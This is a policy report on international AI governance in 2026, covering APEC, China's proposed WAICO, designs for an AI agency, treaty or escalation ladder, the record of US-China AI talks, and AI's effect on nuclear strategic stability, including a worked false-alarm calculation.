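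Two days before the summit ended, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings, announced that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but he gave no details, according to Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (2026). The leaders' "Shenzhen Outlook" has 23 points, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), a Paraguayan news report, but its treatment of AI is thin. On AI regulation, which many had expected China to push, the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion. They also mentioned the five-year AI initiative they had adopted in 2025, which APEC (2025) introduces in terms of growth, productivity and innovation.

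The Outlook's one passage on danger says members should deal with data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI and other new technologies, according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. "Malicious use" could cover a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, but alongside data leaks and fraud it reads more like a warning about scams. Members struggled to agree on even this modest text. On the eve of its adoption, Taiwan's delegation said members were still arguing over terms, including whether to write "AI" or "SI", the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". The delegation added that the dispute was not simply between Washington and Beijing.

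In his speech to the other leaders, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and added that the United States would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His reasons were mainly economic. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he called the technology the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution, said that Americans had invented it and led the world in it, and credited it with "extraordinary prosperity and growth". He also said that such rules would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to the US broadcaster VOA.

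Trump described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. He did not explain who would manage a bad element that began in another country. In June 2026, his administration issued an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The scheme may reduce the risk from American models, but it does nothing about the risk from Chinese ones.

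Trump does not object to every international understanding. According to VOA, he and Xi agreed on the same trip that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although neither government put this in a written statement. Trump appears to distinguish between a promise exchanged with one rival and rules written by many countries. While his administration lasts, the organizers of a worldwide forum will have to respect that distinction if they want the United States to take part.

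### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in place of the existing ones. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that autumn's APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump had left early. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi argued the organization could set governance rules, boost cooperation and make AI a "public good for the international community".

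At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mostly from the Global South, which is consistent if China is the twenty-ninth signatory. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and that few senior figures had signed. They saw the agreement as more display than commitment. As of August 2026, Chinese officials were still working to set up the organization, probably in Shanghai.

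China presents WAICO mainly as a way to help other countries build their own AI and close what it calls the "intelligence gap". That appeals to the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva. An action plan that China's economic planning agency released at the Shanghai conference does list security governance as one of eight areas of cooperation. But members without frontier developers can do little about the gravest risks by themselves, and the United States, which has the most powerful models, is not a member.

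Beijing's position also leaves unclear what rules a separate organization in Shanghai would set, because Chinese officials want the United Nations to be the main channel for AI standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) with mostly Chinese contributors, makes a fuller case for a UN-centred system. It blames export controls and "zero-sum" thinking for reducing the room for cooperation.

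The United States has responded to WAICO by rejecting AI regulation through international bodies generally and by gathering its own partners in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the US sought talks on AI because it was alarmed by China's new partnerships. The timing counts against this, because Trump said he and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, two months before the signing in Shanghai.

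### What a new leaders' forum would add

Most of the leaders a forum like GAISF would bring together already have occasions to meet, which weakens the simplest argument for creating one. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and discussed Ukraine and cuts to nuclear arsenals. Most of the other leaders on SCSP's list can meet every year at the G20. Another summit would add little if it only gathered the same people.

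A new leaders' forum could keep its agenda fixed on these risks and involve defence and intelligence officials. Commerce and technology ministries prepare most of what the G20 and APEC say about AI, and they cannot speak for nuclear commanders or intelligence agencies. The UN's dialogue and scientific panel are not allowed to discuss military AI. Other UN bodies do discuss it, but their debates do not bring together the leaders and commanders who would have to prevent an accidental war. A leaders' forum could bring them together, because a president can order the defence ministry, the spy agencies and the technology regulator to prepare a single position. The forum could also agree in advance that any member may call an urgent session, so that leaders would not have to wait for the next annual summit.

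Existing leaders-level bodies show how easily discussion can move away from the gravest risks. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, in which heads of state and government from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore sit with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. Its first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is a worthy aim but much easier to agree on than limits on frontier models.

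Leaders can move governments quickly, but a forum that rests on their personal agreement cannot hold those governments to anything after an election. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration under Joe Biden but refused to sign the Paris one 15 months later, three weeks after Trump took office. The more ambitious proposals try to solve this problem with institutions and law.

### An agency, a treaty or a ladder

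The best-known proposal is for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested such an agency for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In Chapel Hill in September 2026, Altman supported the administration's hands-off approach but still spoke up for international oversight, so the idea still has support among people who dislike most regulation.

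An inspectorate could uncover facts that delegations would not volunteer at a summit. A state under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using measurements, seals, cameras and samples. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would probably start with computing hardware, because large data centres use a lot of power and only a few firms make the advanced chips. Governments would declare their big clusters and the training runs on them. Inspectors would check those declarations against chip records, electricity use and computer logs, and test the finished models for dangerous abilities.

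The agency would need access to only a few countries, since the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. But a state that wanted to cheat would hide a cluster, and better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer chips. Inspectors can use computer logs to check how much computing a training run used, but not what the model learned. Tests can reveal that, but only for the abilities that testers think to look for. Inspectors would also get close to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy, unlike uranium.

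The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, are exempt from compulsory IAEA inspections, though they open some civilian sites by choice. An AI agency that copied this exemption would inspect countries such as Brazil but not the two that build nearly all frontier models. An AI agency would have to inspect the strongest states first, which the IAEA has never done.

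A non-proliferation treaty for AI would go beyond inspection and set limits. Under the nuclear treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers pledged to pursue disarmament. In an AI version, states without frontier models might agree not to train or obtain systems with certain dangerous abilities. The leading states would share safe and useful models, accept safeguards on their own work and stop their companies from releasing the weights of the most dangerous systems. Because a treaty binds a state rather than a president, it could survive a change of government, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. States could still leave, however. The nuclear treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

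The AI bargain looks harder to strike. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly because fissile material is scarce and difficult to make, whereas anyone can easily copy a released model. A treaty against the spread of powerful models would also be politically difficult, because China would have to restrict the main benefit it offers other countries, and many of those countries would suspect a cartel. Jiang told the ministers in Chapel Hill that openness is in AI's "genes" and a way to narrow the digital divide. Eastland reports that in the same week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

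Under both designs, enforcement is weak against the most powerful states. Agencies and treaties of this kind refer serious violations to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto any action against themselves. Denying chips to a violator would work against most countries but hardly against the United States, whose companies design the best ones. An agreement between the leading states would have to rest on reciprocity, with each side complying because the other could stop if it didn't. That makes verification more important, since neither government will hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

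Governments must also consent, which can take a very long time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but never ratified it. Yet the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations is already running and detects nuclear tests. This suggests that scientists could usefully develop and test ways to verify an AI agreement before governments agree on what to verify.

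The third design is a ladder that moves an issue from experts to leaders as the risk grows. Experts would routinely collect test results and incident reports. If a model exceeded a preset threshold or an incident crossed a border, the matter would go to regulators and officials. Ministers would take over if those officials could not contain it, and leaders would meet only for a danger of mass casualties or a military crisis. Unlike a summit, the ladder would operate all year and would not require a president's attention for questions that engineers can settle.

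Parts of such a ladder exist in other fields. The Financial Stability Board passes expert warnings up to the G20's finance ministers, as it did over frontier AI in August 2026. In public health, countries report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization, and an expert committee advises its director-general on whether to declare an international emergency. The World Internet Conference's 2026 study supports a similar gradation for AI, with quick containment for frequent harms. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down.

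An escalation ladder needs less law than a treaty and is less intrusive than an inspectorate. But it depends heavily on incident reports at its lowest level, and most countries still lack stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. It also needs a rule about who can move an issue upward. If every member must agree, the government that caused the problem will block it. If any member can raise anything, governments may report less to the experts for fear that the issue will reach the world's leaders. Disagreement among experts can also cause delays longer than some cyberattacks last. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's committee on the new coronavirus was split at its first meeting, and the organization did not declare an emergency until a week later.

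The ladder is the only one of these designs that governments could begin without first solving verification. It could start as a shared list of thresholds and telephone numbers. The agency and the treaty offer much more protection if they work, but neither yet has reliable verification methods or great powers willing to take part.

### A few capable states or everyone?

Each design has to settle who belongs. One argument for a small group is that few countries hold the technology. The United States and China can prevent most of the harm that comes from training new frontier models, and adding a dozen more states could cover the important chipmakers and nuclear powers. A small group can also share secrets, such as how a model helps someone make a pathogen, and stay on the subject. In the Geneva dialogue, catastrophic risk gets less attention because every government brings its own priorities,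 most of which are legitimate and more immediate.

The G20's experience complicates this. Its members include most of the states that matter, yet they produced only a text favoring less regulation. A small group acts only when its strongest members want it to, and otherwise does as little as a large one.

The case for wide membership is partly moral. People everywhere would suffer from an engineered pandemic or a failure of shared computer systems, and those who bear a risk have some claim to a say in it. The countries that created the risk are poor judges of how much is acceptable. The case is also practical, because rules that only the leading states accept would push some of the riskiest work to places that never agreed to them. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Countries shut out of the group will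 be slow to cooperate with its inspectors, and China is already offering them another organization to join.

Wide membership matters more for biological weapons and open models than for nuclear crises or the largest training runs. A small group would be easier to defend if it published its thresholds and admitted any state that accepted the same inspections as the founders. The United States and China would have to accept those inspections first, and neither has offered to.

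## What have official US-China talks on AI produced?

In three years of official talks on AI, the United States and China have made two modest agreements, one to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and one to open a channel for warning each other of incidents. They reached both in September 2026, and each government recorded them separately in about three sentences. In 2024 the two countries also affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has promised the other that it will test or limit any AI model, or disclose anything about one.

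US and Chinese leaders have discussed much more, and in November 2026 US officials announced further understandings without publishing a text. Unpublished understandings are a weak basis for cooperation between these two governments. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) noted that several informal US-China deals had failed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

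### California and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put AI on the official agenda when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They discussed the risks of advanced systems and agreed that their governments should hold talks. Each side recorded the agreement in its own summary of the meeting, but they did not set a date or decide who would attend.

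The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China’s readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* names China's chair as Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The US chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. Both Americans worked on technology, while Yang's job covered relations with the United States as a whole.

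The two delegations explained their approaches to AI risk. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology industry. They agreed on little beyond the general point that AI brings opportunities and risks. Each side again published its own account, and neither account contained a specific commitment. Two years later, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* called the session a "setting up the table" meeting.

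Neither government has explained why so little followed, but their agendas clearly conflicted. Washington wanted to discuss the technology's dangers and had said beforehand that its export controls were not negotiable, while Beijing saw those controls as a large part of the problem. Officials of that rank could not have traded concessions on one issue for concessions on the other. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

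*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva session with the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made that November. The session may have helped by introducing the officials to one another, but the statement came from the leaders themselves six months later, and neither side had hinted at it in its account of the session.

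### Two years without talks

After the nuclear statement, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, mainly to settle a trade war. Xi proposed that the two countries work together on subjects including AI, illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat could not establish how the White House responded.

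People close to the Chinese government kept asking for talks. According to aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for a revival of the official dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but Xi had already raised the subject, so the reluctance in this period seems to have been mostly American.

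### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Mythos model probably helped to change that. Its success in simulated cyberattacks in the spring of 2026 caught the attention of analysts in both countries. Geopolitechs asked in a headline whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Chinese think tank, published an essay that used Mythos as its example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. The think tank argued that only China and the United States could bring the rest of the world toward effective governance.

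The evidence that Mythos caused the talks is circumstantial. It consists of their timing and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. That is the obvious worry about a model that could give a criminal gang the skills of an expert hacking team. But Xi had proposed cooperation on AI months before Mythos appeared, so if the model made a difference, it was more likely in Washington than in Beijing.

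Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. They discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, but they put little in writing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters on the last day. Xinhua's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings* (2026) quotes a list of fields in which the presidents had agreed to expand exchanges, from military relations to tourism, and AI is not on it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and its subtitle refers to promised results for American workers, farmers and industry.

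Bessent first announced the AI dialogue and ranked it among the trip's three most important achievements. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May in answer to a question at a daily briefing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo described "constructive exchanges" between the presidents and said the two countries, as leading AI powers, had a duty to improve governance. He gave no date, participants or topics for the dialogue.

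The two governments may already have wanted different things from the talks. Bessent described a narrow effort against a common enemy, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also reported that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had sounded more ambitious before the summit, when he wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". That would apply to the governments and their companies as well as to criminals.

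Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Asia Times says Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on 21 July. It also says that intellectual property protection, a US grievance, would be near the top of the agenda in Washington, along with the risks of frontier models.

Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing criticized both governments in the weeks before the Washington summit. They pointed out that the United States wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls against China's AI developers. China had asked for technical rather than political discussions but had published no clear agenda or objectives, so the Americans had shaped many of the proposed topics.

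### New York, September 2026

The first session took place within the trade talks. From 20 to 23 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led their countries' economic teams through an eighth round of consultations, first in New York and then in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI discussion on 21 September. Three days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments' first AI dialogue of any kind had been in Geneva.

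China's commerce ministry gave the fullest account on 28 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two teams exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. They agreed that He and Bessent, the lead trade negotiators, would establish a dialogue, that it would meet again before the end of November, and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. The ministry did not name any AI specialist or military officer who took part, or any risk the teams discussed.

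The officials in charge were now much more senior than those in Geneva. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can reach their presidents directly, and they already met often, so the AI talks did not need a separate schedule. But neither is responsible for AI safety or the armed forces. AI also became one item in a negotiation about tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, in which either side could use progress on one subject as leverage on another. In Geneva, the chip dispute had at least been formally separate.

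### The two September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments issued no joint statement but published separate accounts of the results on 26 September. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its wording. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, lists AI seventh among its eight points.

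| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
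| Warning channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Military crisis communication | Not mentioned | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Arms control talks with Russia | Trump argued for them | Not mentioned |

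The two governments' sentences on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. Officials must have negotiated them together, which makes them the firmest result in the record. Both governments have publicly committed to the same two things and would find it hard to deny either.

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" because "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," as he told reporters in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House presented the new term as agreed by both leaders, but the Chinese foreign ministry listed no such agreement and wrote "AI" throughout, as its spokesman did two days later.

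For now this is mostly a matter of style, but it could become a practical problem. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, and no government has said that such a system exists. An official in Washington who took "SI incidents" literally could decide that an attack by an ordinary AI agent fell outside the channel, while an official in Beijing reading "AI incidents" could expect a warning about it. Trump clearly uses "SI" to mean the whole technology, but a different president may be in office when a warning arrives.

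The Americans moved toward the Chinese wording on another phrase. In May the White House described a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September it had added "respect", a word Chinese diplomats have long pressed for, and the American and Chinese texts were identical on this point.

The timing of the talks is also unclear. Accounts place them "by November" (which could mean before the month began), "in November" or, in the Chinese commerce ministry's version, before the end of November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American wording to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, attributing this to the US administration. But the White House wrote of the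 "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, and the Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September.

Both texts omit details needed to use the new arrangements. The governments did not define an incident, specify who would give or receive a warning, or set a date for the channel to open. They also left out the goal Bessent had stressed in May of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He still had that goal in mind, since Yeni Şafak reports that he suggested protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to such groups.

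Some observers thought the modest outcome was useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such contacts can outlast a friendship between two presidents if officials hold the meetings.

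On the day the texts appeared, Trump put limits on what he had agreed to, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. He put the American lead at a year or more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that this confidence gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. If so, his willingness may depend on a lead that is smaller than he thinks, given how closely Chinese open models follow in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

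On 28 September a reporter asked Chinese government spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo welcomed the dialogue as one pathway but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel. China does not want other countries to think it is settling the rules privately with Washington.

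### Bessent's speech in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue so far to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York. In prepared remarks, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

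The item on testing was new, since neither September text mentions it, and it would give the dialogue its first technical content. But Bessent said "we also expect" to do it, and did not say that China had accepted it. Proposals from two Chinese scholars give some reason to think it might, though neither scholar speaks for the government. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a mechanism for communicating about incidents, and the incident mechanism became official policy four months later. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges on testing methods, provided China was not "folded passively" into procedures that the United States had designed alone.

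Bessent's emphasis had also shifted since May, when he presented the talks as a way to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. He now talked about misunderstanding between the two states, which makes each government a possible source of danger to the other. That subject is harder, and it describes more honestly why a warning channel might be necessary.

Bessent said in a speech seven weeks after the summit that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. He told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them, and spent much of the speech on trade.

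### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, and their departments had helped draft the latest restrictions. The American in charge of the AI dialogue was therefore partly responsible for the measures that most annoyed his Chinese counterparts. The presidents still discussed AI, so the dialogue has continued through at least one such dispute.

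Accounts of what Xi and Trump agreed on differ. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary, as The Straits Times describes it, goes a little further, saying that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and would develop an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own summary at that point.

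American officials announced more than this, but they did so in spoken remarks. Bessent described the understanding on military decisions to CNBC, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

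On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, and he made this promise within days of his APEC speech against global rules. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump was under pressure after a string of technology outages in the United States, and he had just replaced the White House's cyber director. He may have wanted to look active, but promising joint rules with China was still a notable way to do it.

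It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. No English-language report from that week describes a separate session on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry did announce that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The ministry had also publicised the September AI session promptly, so its silence about a November one suggests that no separate session took place, though officials could have met without announcing it.

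If the leaders' meeting counted as the session of the AI dialogue, the dialogue has lost some of its purpose, because the presidents could not have had time to compare methods for testing models. They talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times, and also had to discuss Iran, Taiwan, farm exports and chips.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in December. They could use the meeting to publish the guardrails, open the channel or name the people who will run the dialogue. Their trade truce is more urgent because it expires on 10 January 2027, and the same two negotiators, Bessent and He, are responsible for both trade and AI.

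| Date and place | Level | Participants | Written result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Leaders | Biden and Xi | Separate summaries that promise government talks |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Senior officials | Yang Tao; Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra | Separate summaries with no specific commitment |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Leaders | Biden and Xi | Separate summaries that affirm human control over nuclear use |
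| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Leaders | Trump and Xi | Chinese spokesman's confirmation on 19 May that a dialogue will be held |
| 20–23 September 2026, New York and Washington | Cabinet | Bessent and He Lifeng | Chinese commerce ministry statements on a first session |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Leaders | Trump and Xi | Parallel texts on the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Leaders | Trump and Xi, with Bessent and Rubio | Chinese summary that pledges more cooperation; no joint text |

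## Where does AI fit in US-China talks on strategic stability?

The United States and China have agreed on one written sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 exists only in his spoken remarks. The two countries have no regular nuclear talks that could include AI. Since May 2026 they have also used "strategic stability", an arms-control term, to describe their relationship as a whole, which makes it harder to tell whether a promise of stability concerns nuclear weapons.

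### Why nuclear powers hold back

In arms control, strategic stability means that no country has a strong reason to strike first. *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (Rust, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that each side is sure both could still retaliate with devastating effect. Attacking first then gains nothing, and a government that fears an attack can wait for better information because enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate.

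China has had less reason than the United States to feel sure it could retaliate after a first strike. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that China long kept an arsenal so small that it might not have survived an attack. It relied on "quantitative ambiguity", leaving others unsure how many weapons it had. China now has an estimated 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Chinese specialists tend to argue that this growth supports stability because it makes retaliation certain, while some American specialists see a growing threat. Chinese specialists also worry about Golden Dome, the US missile defence project, which could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

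AI can weaken strategic stability by threatening the forces and command systems that make retaliation certain, by leaving less time to decide, and by producing false warnings.

Nuclear forces survive mainly because they are hard to find. Missile submarines hide at sea, and China moves some of its land-based missiles around on trucks. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) argues that AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike systems make it more likely that the stronger side could find and destroy such forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

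A hypothetical example shows why small improvements in tracking matter. If an attacker can destroy 90% of a country's 600 warheads, 60 survive. If better tracking raises the share to 98%, only 12 survive, and the attacker's missile defences, which would be ineffective against 60, might stop most of them. Merely suspecting that the attacker has reached 98% is enough to make the targeted country build more weapons or put them on higher alert. That suspicion is hard to dispel because governments keep their successes and failures at tracking secret.

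Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch, so command systems matter as much as the weapons. An AI agent that breaks into a military network may only be spying, but the defender could take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Some satellites and communication lines serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes that mistake easier.

Even without AI, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond to a missile launch. A missile fired from one country's territory reaches the other in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. Officers need part of that time to detect and assess the launch. AI could in principle give the president more time. If software does five minutes of analysis in one, the president gains four, but the gain disappears if the rival's forces speed up too. Qi warns that AI-assisted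 fighting could move too fast for human commanders, or "seduce" them, so that an isolated incident grows into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

### A false alarm, worked through

False warnings are most dangerous when a state plans to launch before incoming missiles land. The United States retains that option, and the Pentagon reports that China is developing it.

The following example is invented. Suppose a warning system takes 10 million readings, and a real attack lies behind 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 in all. The system catches 99% of attacks, so it flags 99. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless readings, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Officers therefore see roughly 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. As a formula, the chance that an alarm is real is

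(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

Harmless readings outnumber attacks so heavily that even the system's low error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Some changes to the system help much more than others.

| Change to the invented example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system catches every attack | 1% |
| The system makes a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
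| A second, equally good system with unrelated errors must agree | 91% |
| A real attack lies behind 1 in 100 readings | 91% |

Putting a person between the alarm and the response is not enough, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack. Reviewers need time to check, the authority to say no, and evidence that the warning system did not produce, such as radar data to compare with a satellite image. A reviewer who sees only the same data through the same software adds little. Even with these safeguards, people who have cleared thousands of false alarms may stop looking closely.

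The example is simplified. Nobody knows what share of readings would come from a real attack, but 1 in 100,000 is far too high. At one reading a minute, it would mean a nuclear attack about every ten weeks. At a more realistic rate, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

The chance of an attack also changes with events. In a crisis, officers have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, as the last row of the table shows, but they have to guess how much more. If they wrongly believe that war is close, a false alarm will look convincing. Errors can also share a cause. In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds produced several false launch reports in a row on Stanislav Petrov's screen. Two AI systems trained on similar data could fail in the same way, and an enemy could feed both of them false signals.

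Even a 1% chance that nuclear missiles are on their way is serious, and how a leader should respond also depends on whether the country's own nuclear forces would survive an attack. A president whose forces would survive can wait to see whether the missiles are real, but one who doubts that they would survive has to decide before the missiles would land. If AI makes nuclear forces easier to find, it therefore makes every false alarm more dangerous, even if the warning system gets no worse.

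### The 2024 statement on nuclear use

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They also agreed, in looser terms, that military AI calls for prudence and responsibility.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had run an unofficial (track 2) dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which helped prepare the subject for official talks. Such dialogue was especially useful in 2024 because China suspended official arms-control talks that July to protest US arms sales to Taiwan.

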